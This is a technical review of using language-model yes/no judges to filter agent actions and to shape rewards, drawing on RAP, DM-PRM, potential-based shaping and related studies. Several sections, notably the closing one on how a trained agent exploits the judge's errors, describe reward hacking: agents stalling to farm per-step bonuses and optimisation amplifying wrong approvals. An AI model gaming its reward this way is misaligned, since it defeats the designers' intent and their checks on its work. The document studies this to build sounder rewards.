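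SayCanPay also plans beyond the next action. It can extend several partial plans with the language model's suggestions and keep those with the best total scores. It completes the plan before the agent acts, so it can't correct the plan if a step fails.

Yes/no scores from a general model for "Would this work now?" and "Would this help toward the goal?" could replace the two trained factors. This would remove the training, but if one error about the situation lowers both scores, multiplying them counts that error twice.

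### RAP: using "Yes" to steer a search

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, did use a yes/no question. Their method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), has a language model propose steps, predict what each step leads to, and evaluate the steps. For the evaluation, the program asks "Is this reasoning step correct?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as a reward. (Like TOPReward's formula, this leaves out the negative answer.)

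The rewards guide Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four operations:

1. Starting from the present state, follow the most promising branch to its end.
2. Have the model propose actions there and predict the state after each one.
3. Continue from one of the new states with the best-looking actions until the plan ends.
4. Use the rewards along the way to update the value of every action on the path.

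To decide which branch is most promising, the search compares

Q(s, a) + w · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q is the action's estimated value, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts the times the search has tried the action there, and w sets how much the search explores. Suppose w = 1 and the search has visited a state seven times. It has tried "put mug on table" six times, with a value of 0.6, and "go to microwave" once, with a value of 0.4. The totals are 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 for "put mug on table" and 0.4 + 1.39 = 1.79 for "go to microwave", so the search tries "go to microwave" next. A low score delays an action here but doesn't exclude it, and later rewards can raise its value.

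Hao and colleagues tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, a model that is very weak by current standards. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, a program listed the legal moves. With 20 rounds of search, RAP solved 88% of the problems that needed four moves, compared with 2% when the model wrote a plan without searching. But the main version of this experiment didn't use the yes/no reward. It combined the likelihood of each action's words with the number of goal conditions the predicted state met. The researchers then tried other combinations of rewards.

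| Rewards that guided the search | Blocksworld problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 14% |
| Goal conditions met | 21% |
| Likelihood of the action | 46% |
| Likelihood and goal conditions | 88% |
| All three | 91% |

The probability of "Yes" was somewhat informative, since using it as the reward worked better than using no reward. But it was the weakest of the three rewards when each was used alone, and adding it to the other two improved the result by only 3 points.

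In a test on the first 300 problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the basic reward was how often the model's repeated answers to a subquestion agreed. Adding the probability of "Yes" raised accuracy from 35.0% to 41.0% with one round of search, but only from 44.7% to 45.0%, or one problem, with ten rounds. Adding the action's likelihood instead of the probability of "Yes" lowered the ten-round accuracy to 42.3%. The yes/no score helped most in this test when the search was short, perhaps because further rounds corrected the same mistakes.

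On logic problems, where the probability of "Yes" was the only reward, RAP gave a correct proof 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The score wasn't zero-shot, because Hao and colleagues put labelled examples in the prompt. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the score and how much from the search.

### Correct facts, wrong action

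Current models are far better than LLaMA-33B at judging a situation, but they may still choose the wrong action. In the October 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, 18 systems answered factual questions about a situation and separately chose an action. Seventeen were fast systems, which choose without writing any reasoning, and the other was a reasoning model, GPT-6.1.

| System | All facts right | Action right | Action wrong when all facts right | Action wrong when a fact was wrong | Share of wrong actions with all facts right |
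|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 60% | 63% | 31% | 48% | 49% |
| Jev | 83% | 76% | 21% | 38% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 81% | 17% | 32% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 | 94% | 88% | 11% | 30% | 85% |

For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came with correct answers to all the factual questions. This share (last column) rises with accuracy, partly because a model that nearly always gets the facts right will make most of its mistakes when it has them right. But misreading the situation still matters, since Jev chose wrongly almost twice as often when it had a fact wrong (previous two columns).

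Some of the "wrong" actions were also as good as the right ones. For GPT-6.1, an exact calculation showed that this was true of 34% of its wrong actions with correct facts in ALFWorld and 96% in TextWorld. In ordinary situations, the factual questions may also not cover everything the decision depends on.

The researchers generated 1,200 situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules fully determined the action. The agent had to apply the first rule whose condition held. Jev chose correctly 79% of the time when given the history and 100% of the time when given only a list of the facts. It also answered the factual questions almost perfectly, so the difficulty lay in gathering facts scattered through the history and applying the rules to them. Adding Jev's own factual answers to the prompt raised its accuracy to 97%, and having a program apply the rules to those answers raised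 it to 99.6%. Asking again only when Jev's confidence in its first choice was below 0.7 gave 93% accuracy, with a second request in 38% of cases.

This remedy needs explicit rules. In 2,783 situations from the main benchmark, adding Jev's own factual answers raised its accuracy by only 2 points. Stating the next subgoal had helped Jev most in ALFWorld, where it named the right subgoal in 67% of situations. But in 37% of its wrong choices there, Jev had answered every factual question and the subgoal question correctly when asked separately.

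Having several judges vote may not help much either, because the 14 most competent fast systems tended to fail in the same situations. They sometimes chose the wrong action despite getting the facts right, and 56% of these mistakes occurred in situations where at least half of the systems made this kind of mistake. The share would have been 16% if the mistakes had been spread at random. All 14 systems failed in 141 situations. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of those, at about 70 times Jev's cost.

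### When confidence is informative

A program that switches to another method when the judge's confidence is low needs the judge to give lower probabilities when it is wrong. Deußer and colleagues tested this by having Jev play five games, choosing from a list of legal actions at every step. Its best result was in Blackjack, where it made the optimal choice in 90% of its decisions over 5,000 hands. It was right 99.9% of the time when it gave its choice a probability of at least 0.9, and 73% of the time when the probability was below 0.6.

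In three of the other games, the researchers compared the average probability of Jev's choices that matched a reference action with the average for those that didn't.

| Game | Games won by Jev | Probability of right choices | Probability of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 42% | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| BabyAI-Text | 21% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| FrozenLake | 13% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In FrozenLake, the player crosses slippery ice with holes in it and may slip sideways on any move. Pushing against a wall can be the best move, because then no slip leads into a hole. Jev moved right or down, toward the goal, in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions, although moving left or up was optimal in about half of them. An optimal player reached the goal in 75% of games and a random one in 7%. No threshold could have caught Jev's errors, because its probabilities were almost the same for good and bad moves.

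The researchers then tested different prompts on 500 fixed positions. Jev chose an optimal move in 32% of them with the original prompt and in 37% when the prompt told it to prefer moves that couldn't slip into a hole. Accuracy rose to 62% when each option listed the squares where the move might end and the probability of each. Listing these outcomes is a simple form of the lookahead in code that had helped Jev in ALFWorld.

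BabyAI-Text describes a grid of objects in sentences and gives missions such as "go to the grey ball". On the first step, Jev agreed with an expert program 52% of the time. From the seventh step on, it agreed only 7% of the time, less than the 17% expected from choosing at random. It mostly walked into objects and walls. After the first step, 96% of its forward moves hit one, and it tried again even when the prompt contained three identical observations. Longer instructions stated the goal, described each action and advised against repeating an action that changes nothing. With them, the success rate rose from 21% to 26%, which could be chance, and 94% of the forward moves still hit something.

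Repetition also hurt Jev in ALFWorld, where 45% of its steps repeated one of the previous two steps with the same result, compared with 2% for the expert program. It once ran the same command 46 times in a row. Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself less in ALFWorld (27%) but more in BabyAI-Text (89%), so the problem isn't specific to Jev.

In these games and in Li and colleagues' tests of actions, the models divided their probability among the options in a list. Asking a separate yes/no question about each command might give different results, but the model would still be given the same history. The BabyAI-Text results give little reason to expect a model to detect by itself that it is stuck.

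### A procedure for a live agent

These results suggest giving the judge a smaller role and leaving the rest to ordinary code. Nobody has tested the following four steps together, but each addresses a failure described above.

**1. Applying the environment's rules.** If the environment lists its valid commands, the program should use that list instead of asking the judge what is possible. On a robot, code can check simple conditions, such as whether the gripper is empty. Code should also check the few actions that the agent can't undo. In WebShop, for example, it can block "Buy now" until the agent has chosen the requested size and colour. In 9 of the 15 cooking games that Jev lost, it had cooked an ingredient in a way the recipe didn't call for. A program could have checked the cooking method against the recipe.

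**2. Score the remaining commands and keep several.** Keeping the best five, for example, always leaves the agent something to choose from, whereas a fixed threshold can exclude every command. If the program uses a threshold, the threshold should be set on labelled cases so that nearly all useful commands pass. The program can also let the agent occasionally try an excluded command, as in the calculation with ε, if the command is harmless.

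**3. The program should have a fallback for when every score is low.** If 35 commands all score below 0.2, even the highest may not be worth running. The judge's scores may be wrong, or the agent may need to look for something first. The program can switch off the filter and let the agent choose from all the valid commands, ask a reasoning model for the next subgoal, or ask a person. The fallback needs separate yes/no scores, since probabilities over a list don't show whether any option is good. It won't catch a mistaken high score, such as the 0.79 for the cold mug.

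**4. Detecting repetition in code.** The program should record each observation, the command that followed and the result. If a command changed nothing, the program should remove it from the options until something else changes. It should also watch for loops of two or more steps, such as putting the mug in the cabinet and taking it out again. Where results are random, the program should allow several tries of the same command, because repeatedly moving into a wall can be the best strategy in FrozenLake.

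The program can also record which places the agent has searched. Li and colleagues found that when Jev still had to find an object in ALFWorld, its accuracy fell from 72% to 48% once the history was longer than seven steps. But putting such a record in the prompt can lower accuracy. When the agent had seen one needed object but not another, a summary that included the unsearched places led Gemma to search when it should have fetched the object it had seen, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 34%. It is safer for the program to use the record to rule out a second search of an empty cabinet, while still allowing the agent to return there with the mug.

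## Using the score as a reward in training

An agent trained on the score changes its policy to collect more of it, and one way to do that is to take more steps. This can cause problems even when the judge makes no serious mistakes.

### A bonus for every step

The simplest scheme gives the agent its yes/no score as a reward after every action, plus a reward of 1 for finishing the task. In the attempt where the agent put the mug away cold before heating it, Jev's 12 scores averaged 0.62 with the whole trajectory. They add up to 7.4, or 8.4 with the reward for finishing. Jev gave 0.23 to looking around a second time. If it kept giving 0.23, an agent that only looked around for all 50 steps would collect 11.5, more than the agent that finished the task.

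A larger reward for success helps only partly. With a reward of 10, finishing the task earns 17.4, so the agent no longer does better by looking around. But putting the cold mug in the cabinet scored 0.60 and taking it out again scored 0.50, so 25 rounds of this earn 27.5. Moving the mug in and out for 38 steps and finishing the task in the remaining 12 earns even more, 38.3. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, no reward for success is large enough to stop the agent from stalling first. A real judge would probably give lower scores as the repetition went on, but stalling still adds to the total as long as the scores stay above zero.

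The problem is older than language models. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learning program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

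### Paying for the change in the score

The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They paid the agent for the change in a score instead of the score itself. The score of a state s is its potential, Φ(s). When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward loses in value with each step of delay. This method is potential-based shaping.

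In the example below, the judge estimates the task's probability of success after each action. The numbers are invented, γ is 1, and the judge wrongly gives a high estimate after the agent puts the cold mug in the cabinet.

| Action | Old score | New score | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| take the mug out again | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| heat the mug | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
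| put the hot mug in the cabinet (task ends) | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |

The agent now earns nothing by moving the cold mug in and out, although the judge's answers are as wrong as before. The final bonus is negative because the program sets the score to 0 when the attempt ends, but the agent also gets its reward for success then.

The bonuses cancel in the same way for any sequence of actions. Over an attempt of T steps, their discounted sum is

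(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these scores cancel. Since the program sets Φ(s_T) to 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), or −0.40 in the example, whatever the agent does. Adding the same constant to every policy's total can't change which policy is best.

The same holds in the middle of an attempt. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Klassen shows that the bonuses change this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in the state, the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this when the designer knows nothing about the environment's dynamics and rewards.

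For the guarantee to hold, Φ must be a function of the state alone. A text agent's state can be the whole transcript so far, so "Will the task succeed from here?" qualifies if the judge receives only that transcript. The progress question doesn't qualify, because it scores an action. A score given with hindsight doesn't qualify either, because Φ(s₀) would depend on what the agent did later, so the agent could change the total. Random variation in the judge's answers matters less, as long as the program asks about each state once and uses that number both as the new score at one step and as the old score at the next.

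The zero at the end is easy to forget. Without it, an attempt that runs out of time with the cold mug in the cabinet keeps its +0.20, and the agent learns to end attempts in states that score well.

Potential-based bonuses also have no effect in plain GRPO, which uses each attempt's total reward. With γ = 1, the bonuses add the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the total for every attempt at a task, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. The bonuses can only help a method that credits steps separately.

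The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how long the agent takes to find it. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a). Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonuses have the same effect as adding Φ(s) to this table before training starts. The judge's scores therefore act as initial estimates, and the agent needs time to correct bad ones. If they are too low, the agent may take exponentially long to reach the goal even once. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that adding a constant to the potential can speed up learning, because how well the bonuses work depends on the initial estimates and the environment's rewards.

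### DM-PRM: a credit for each step

The largest gains from a yes/no score in training come from a method that doesn't use potentials. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, trained agents with scores from Jev. Their method, DM-PRM, uses a decision model as a process reward model, which scores the steps of an attempt, either alone or along with its result. It uses a version of the progress question with hindsight, the combination that worked best for Liu and colleagues.

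After each round of attempts, the program sends Jev the task, the first observation and a log of every action and the environment's response. For each step, it asks Jev one yes/no question about whether the step made progress. For ALFWorld, the question lists what should get a yes, such as going to an unsearched place that could hold a needed object, and what should get a no, such as repeating a step or returning to a searched place without a reason. The last line of the log records whether the attempt succeeded. A request holds up to 24 questions, so a 50-step attempt takes three requests.

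The program then compares each step's score p with the scores of all the steps in the eight attempts at the same task. If these have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the step's credit c and its new advantage A are

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

A = A_GRPO + w · c

where w is a weight that the designer chooses. The floor of 0.1 keeps the program from inflating tiny differences. If all the scores in a group lie between 0.05 and 0.08, the differences are probably noise, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would turn them into large credits.

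For a worked example, take a mean of 0.15, which was Jev's average in the first round on ALFWorld, and suppose that σ is 0.20. Jev gave an average of 0.48 to steps that reached a new place and 0.06 to steps that had no effect. The credits are (0.48 − 0.15) / 0.20 = +1.65 and (0.06 − 0.15) / 0.20 = −0.45. With w = 1, these are the advantages:

| Result of the attempts | GRPO alone | Reached a new place | Had no effect |
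|---|---|---|---|
| All eight failed | 0 | +1.65 | −0.45 |
| Four succeeded, including this one | +1 | +2.65 | +0.55 |
| Four succeeded, but this one failed | −1 | +0.65 | −1.45 |

The top row matters most at the start of training. In the first round, all eight attempts failed for 9 of the 16 tasks in ALFWorld and 14 of the 16 in WebShop. GRPO gets no training signal about the task from a group of attempts that all fail, though a small penalty still teaches the agent to avoid invalid commands. In the nine failed ALFWorld groups, the agent went somewhere new or opened or handled an object in only 21% of all steps, but in 93% of the tenth of steps with the highest credit.

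An idle step can still have a positive advantage if the attempt succeeded, as in the middle row. The credit reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

### Why WebShop needed a different baseline

Before training, Fan and colleagues calculated the average score for each kind of action in the first round. These are some of the averages:

| ALFWorld action | Average score | WebShop action | Average score |
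|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.40 | go back to search | 0.47 |
| take | 0.37 | search | 0.46 |
| put | 0.37 | open a product | 0.25 |
| heat, cool or clean | 0.35 | select an option | 0.18 |
| look or examine | 0.09 | buy | 0.08 |
| no effect | 0.06 | no effect | 0.06 |
| **all steps** | **0.15** | **all steps** | **0.20** |

In ALFWorld, the actions that complete a task score above the average for all steps. In WebShop, an agent can succeed only by buying, but buying scores far below the average. Jev's low scores were correct, because the untrained agent mostly bought the wrong products, which didn't help. But if the program compares every step with the same average, it rewards searching and punishes buying, so the agent learns to browse instead of buying. In a trial run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts within three rounds.

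For WebShop, the researchers therefore replaced μ with the average score for steps of the same kind in the group, meaning steps with the same page type and action type, such as buying from a product page. Suppose that purchases average 0.08 and σ is 0.25. A purchase that scores 0.90 gets a credit of (0.90 − 0.08) / 0.25 ≈ +3.3, and one that scores 0.03 gets −0.2. Because the credits for each kind add up to zero, the agent can learn from them which product to buy, but it has to learn whether to buy from the outcomes.

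As an exception, the program counts a click with no effect as the most common kind of action on that page, and so compares it with actions that do have an effect. If these clicks formed their own kind, the program would compare them only with each other, and their average credit would be zero.

### Results and cost

The agent was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small model that Liu and colleagues also trained, and training again lasted 150 rounds of 128 attempts. Fan and colleagues added the credit to GRPO and to two methods that already credit steps separately. GiGPO, by Feng and colleagues, compares actions taken from identical states, and GraphGPO builds a graph of the states that the attempts visit. The table gives success rates.

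| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO + DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO + DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO + DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gains over GRPO are solid. The researchers ran GRPO themselves, using the same code and, on ALFWorld, the same training games. They trained three times with each method on ALFWorld, and the gain appeared in all three runs and on all six types of task. Some smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. On WebShop, the results for GiGPO alone had a standard deviation of 7.6 points between runs, more than twice its gain from the credit.

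The standard WebShop test has a flaw that affects all of these methods. Because of how it shuffles the shopping requests, 91% of an environment's test requests are also training requests for a given group of attempts. On a split with no shared requests, success was 69.2% for GRPO and 77.0% with the credit, a smaller gain than on the standard test. Each figure comes from a single run.

On two-object tasks in familiar rooms, GiGPO did worse with the credit than without it, succeeding on 67.8% of them rather than 81.1%. Liu and colleagues' agent, trained with a similar question, also did relatively badly on two-object tasks. The second object often requires returning to a place the agent has already visited, and such returns mostly count as wasted under the question. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because in new rooms GRPO with the credit beat GiGPO on these tasks.

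Scoring took about ten seconds per round, less than 2% of the training time, and each ALFWorld run cost $18 to $19 in calls to Jev. The runs with the credit finished sooner than the GRPO runs on the same games, because the agent learned to finish its tasks and its attempts became shorter. On four sets of problems about locating errors, Jev cost $0.06 to $0.73 per 1,000 items, compared with $10.70 to $27.20 for Claude Sonnet 5, a general model.

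### A hand-written rule in place of the judge

A simple program can also detect useless steps, so Fan and colleagues tested whether the judge was necessary. Their rule scored a step 0 if the game replied "Nothing happens", if the command was invalid, or if the step repeated an earlier one with the same result. Every other step scored 1. The program standardised these scores and added them with the same weight as Jev's. The table shows ALFWorld success after 60 rounds, with one run of each kind.

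| Training signal | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| GRPO + rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GRPO + Jev's scores | 72.1% | 82.9% |

The rule removed actions without effect faster than Jev's scores did. But looking around, checking the inventory and examining objects all produce a reply, so they satisfied the rule and the agent did them more often. Success rose at first, then fell below that of GRPO alone. With Jev's scores, these actions dropped from 23% of steps to 3%.

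This rule was crude, and a rule that scored looking around as 0 might have done much better. The experiment supports the claim that a bad step score can undo the training more strongly than the claim that no rule could replace a judge.

### What the credit changes

Fan and colleagues state that their credit is not potential-based and can change the final policy. It is equivalent to treating the scores as rewards with a discount factor of zero, so each action gets credit for its own score and none for the scores that follow. This removes the incentive to stall shown in the earlier arithmetic. Under a raw bonus, an agent that finishes the task loses all later bonuses, but under DM-PRM those later scores don't count toward the finishing action's credit. Because DM-PRM also subtracts the average, a step earns positive credit only if it scores above that average.

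The credit can still lead the agent to take actions that the judge scores highly more often than the task requires. The judge's question rewards visiting new places, and agents trained with GRPO and the credit went to new places in 37.5% of their steps, compared with 14.0% for GRPO alone and 23.7% for GiGPO. They solved more tasks than GiGPO agents within 50 steps but fewer within ten (53.4%, compared with 62.9% for GiGPO, in familiar rooms). The extra exploration may help agents solve harder tasks while slowing them somewhat on easy ones.

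The scores also depend partly on the outcome, because the log given to Jev includes how the attempt ended. A judge could give high scores to every step of a successful attempt, which would add nothing to GRPO. The researchers found that, over the first 25 rounds of an ALFWorld run, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in the scores and the outcome only 7%. Actions that had no effect scored equally low in successful and failed attempts.

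### Rewards for reaching subgoals

An earlier idea was to give the agent a bonus only when it reaches a subgoal, such as picking up a key. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, tested whether language models could recognise when an agent reached a subgoal, without further training. They used KeyRoom, a small game in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. They collected 256 single steps from random play, each with the game's text map before and after it, and a person labelled them. They deliberately made the sample rich in subgoals, so 171 steps achieved one and 85 didn't.

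Open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters answered true or false for each subgoal. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B when given a map of the whole game screen.

| Subgoals | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.50 | 3 of 85 |
| Chosen by the model | 0.71 | 0.96 | 66 of 85 |

Given the two subgoals, the model missed half of the achievements but rarely reported one that hadn't happened. When it chose its own subgoals, it found nearly all of the achievements but wrongly reported one on most of the other steps. The researchers note that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model's subgoals could differ from the person's. But some of the model's subgoals would make poor rewards anyway. In one answer, Llama listed "avoid obstacles" as a subgoal and marked it as achieved because the agent had moved without hitting a wall, so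 an agent could earn that reward at almost every step.

False alarms would also matter more in real training, where few steps achieve anything. If one step in 100 reached a subgoal, only about one in eight of the steps flagged by even the careful version would be correct. Pignatelli and colleagues trained no agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much false alarms would hurt training. They also acknowledge that their bonus doesn't preserve the best policy.

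Using a count of subgoals as a potential can make it safe to reward them. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write a plan for a task. For long tasks, they set Φ(s) to the number of the plan's subgoals that were true in state s, so an agent that undoes a subgoal loses the bonus it got for reaching it. The plans helped three learning algorithms learn faster in several games, and helped most when a program checked the plan for impossible steps. The language model wrote the plan in advance and didn't judge any of the agent's actions.

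### Imitating the judge, then dropping it

The judge can also help with training without supplying a reward. In *The Blindfolded Controller* (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a decision model called d3-turbo first plays the game, choosing from a list of actions at each step. A small network learns to imitate its choices, then trains on the environment's own rewards with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. The decision model is not used in this second stage.

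A second version adds a step before PPO starts. The network plays, the decision model labels each state the network reaches with the action the model would have chosen, and the network trains again on all the data. This procedure, called DAgger, teaches the network to recover from its own mistakes. The table gives the average total reward in seven tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | PPO alone | Decision model alone | Imitation, then PPO | With DAgger, then PPO |
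|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 185.3 | 209.0 | 263.5 | 269.3 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 0.0 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Driving on a motorway | 21.7 | 22.7 | 21.5 | 22.9 |
| Parking | −16.9 | −19.4 | −15.6 | −26.2 |
| Crossing four rooms | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Crossing six rooms | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Skiing | −3,899 | −3,677 | −3,348 | −3,351 |

Imitation helped most where PPO alone never found the reward. In the hill task, PPO alone learned to keep the car still, because pushing the car incurs a small penalty and the car never reached the flag. In the spacecraft task, one recorded landing of 357 decisions was enough to start training. The final policy landed in all 20 test attempts, while the decision model landed in 18.

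At least one of the two versions beat PPO alone on each of the seven tasks, but neither version did so on all seven. PPO ran with default settings, and tuning might have improved its results. In the two tasks with rooms, the trained agents never matched the decision model.

A mistake by the judge does less lasting harm here than in DM-PRM. It affects the starting policy, but after that the agent learns only from the environment's reward. However, the method needs a judge that can sometimes complete the task itself, while a judge that only scores steps doesn't need that ability.

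It also needs few calls during training, and the final policies need none. Training the spacecraft policy without DAgger took 480 calls, about as many as the decision model would make in one and a half landings if it controlled the spacecraft itself. Among the tasks with rooms, crossing six rooms took the most calls, 25,094 with DAgger.

### Judges and trained value functions

The usual source of step-by-step credit in reinforcement learning is a value function, which estimates the total reward the agent will get from a given state. PPO trains one, called the critic, alongside the policy. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action with reward r is

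A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the critic's estimate. This is the environment's reward plus a potential-based bonus with V as the potential. Klassen points out that the value function of the best policy would be an ideal potential, because no state would then promise more future reward than another and the agent could judge each action by its immediate result.

A critic learns from outcomes, so it can learn to give low scores to attempts with a cold mug in the cabinet, which tend to fail. But its scores are uninformative at the start, when nearly every attempt fails, and training it takes extra memory and computation. A zero-shot judge gives useful scores from the first round, but it isn't trained on outcomes, so failed attempts never correct its score for the cold mug. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with the same small model, PPO, which trains a critic, succeeded on 54.4% of ALFWorld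 tasks and 51.5% of WebShop tasks, less than GRPO, which has no critic. Critics may do better with larger models or more training.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) mixes the two by using the agent's own current value estimate as the potential, so it needs neither outside knowledge nor an outside judge.

Klissarov and colleagues instead showed a language model pairs of observations, asked which one showed more progress, and trained a reward model on the answers. Agents then learned from this model's rewards alone in web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and robot control. It was the only approach in the comparison that worked in all four. Having the language model write a number as the reward did almost as well in short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. The reward model also agreed better with value functions from late in an agent's training than with early ones,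 so the language model's preferences contained some knowledge that an agent would otherwise have to learn. The models were from 2024, and the comparison didn't include token probabilities.

### Settings to decide

The **weight** w sets how much the judge's credit counts relative to the outcome. On ALFWorld, DM-PRM learned faster at first with w = 1, reaching 35.9% success after ten rounds compared with 22.7% for w = 0.3, but w = 0.3 was slightly ahead after 60 rounds. On WebShop, the judge's credit outweighed the outcome at w = 1 and the agent was slow to learn to buy, so Fan and colleagues used 0.3. That value looks like the safer first choice for a new environment, though the ALFWorld comparison used only one run per weight.

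Which baseline to use depends on the average scores from the first round. A single baseline for all actions works if the kinds of action that complete a task score above the overall average. Otherwise, each kind needs its own baseline. Defining the kinds narrowly has a drawback, because a step that is the only one of its kind in a group always gets zero credit.

Because the judge's scores are normalised, their absolute size has almost no effect on the credits. Halving every score halves both p − μ and σ, so the credits stay the same until σ drops below the floor of 0.1. A designer who changes judges should therefore check the spread of the new scores against the floor. DM-PRM adds the credit after GRPO has standardised the outcomes. If the scores were added to the rewards before that, GRPO would merge them into one total per attempt and spread it over all the steps again.

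Researchers have done the least testing on **when to stop** using the score. Khan and colleagues drop the judge before reinforcement learning begins, while Fan and colleagues keep the credit in every update. There is a case for reducing the score's weight as the agent improves. With groups of eight attempts at the same task and a success rate of 90%, every attempt succeeds in at least 0.9⁸ = 43% of groups, if the attempts are independent. GRPO's advantage is zero in those groups, so the judge's scores become the main influence on the policy when the agent has the least to learn from them. A potential-based bonus can stay on because it doesn't change the best policy.

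With any other bonus, the program should regularly measure success on separate tasks, using only the environment's success signal. In the experiment with the hand-written rule, that measure rose early and then fell. A designer watching it could have stopped training and gone back to the best version of the policy.

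## How a trained agent exploits the judge's errors

A judge that scores recorded actions accurately can still fail as a reward. The designer tests it on an untrained agent's actions, but each update makes the agent more likely to take actions the judge scored highly, whether or not the scores were right. After enough updates, the judge is mostly scoring actions that were rare in the test. This happens even if the agent has no information about how the judge works.

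### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose an agent is holding the cold mug and is trained only on the judge's scores. In this made-up example, the judge gives 0.60 to going to the microwave, 0.80 to putting the cold mug in the cabinet, and 0.10 to each of the other commands, which are all useless here. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies an action's probability by eˢ, where s is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

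| Updates | Go to microwave | Put cold mug in cabinet | Other commands | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 78% | 7% | 15% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 35% | 65% | 0% | 0.73 |
| 30 | 7% | 93% | 0% | 0.79 |

For the first ten updates, training seems to work. Then the mistake becomes more common than the right action, while the average score keeps rising. If a score above 0.5 counts as approval, the judge correctly assesses 99% of the agent's actions before training and 7% after 30 updates, although it still scores each action the same way.

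The probability of the mistake relative to the right action grows by about 22% per update, so the mistake takes 17 updates to become as likely as the right action, which starts out 30 times as likely. If the mistake's probability had started at 0.01% instead of 1%, this would have taken 40 updates, and a test set of 1,000 recorded actions would probably not have contained the mistake. In real training, an update can only reinforce an action the agent has tried, so some very rare mistakes are never reinforced.

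*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic rewards used to train language models, mostly on mathematics and code. In one study, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Another study, which involved no training, found that a judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. An agent's mistakes may therefore get harder to detect simply because the agent improves.

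### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

The error in the example is a wrong approval, a high score for an action that doesn't help. Training makes the agent take such actions more often. A wrong rejection, a low score for a useful action, makes the agent take that action less often. The error stops mattering if the agent can switch to another useful action, but without an alternative, a wrong rejection can be as harmful as a wrong approval. For example, only the microwave heats mugs, and Jev scored opening the microwave at 0.20 when given only the steps so far.

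Errors that strike at random do less damage, because the agent can't learn to cause them. Suppose a judge that answers 1 or 0 approves a share f of useless actions and rejects a share g of useful ones. The average difference in score between useful and useless actions is then

J = 1 − f − g

If the judge wrongly approves 10% of bad actions and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, J is 0.8, so the training signal is 20% weaker but still points in the right direction. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%. Even when errors are random, wrong approvals do somewhat more harm than wrong rejections. In a programming test with J at 0.3, models scored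 14.6 when most errors were wrong approvals, 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, and 20.8 without errors.

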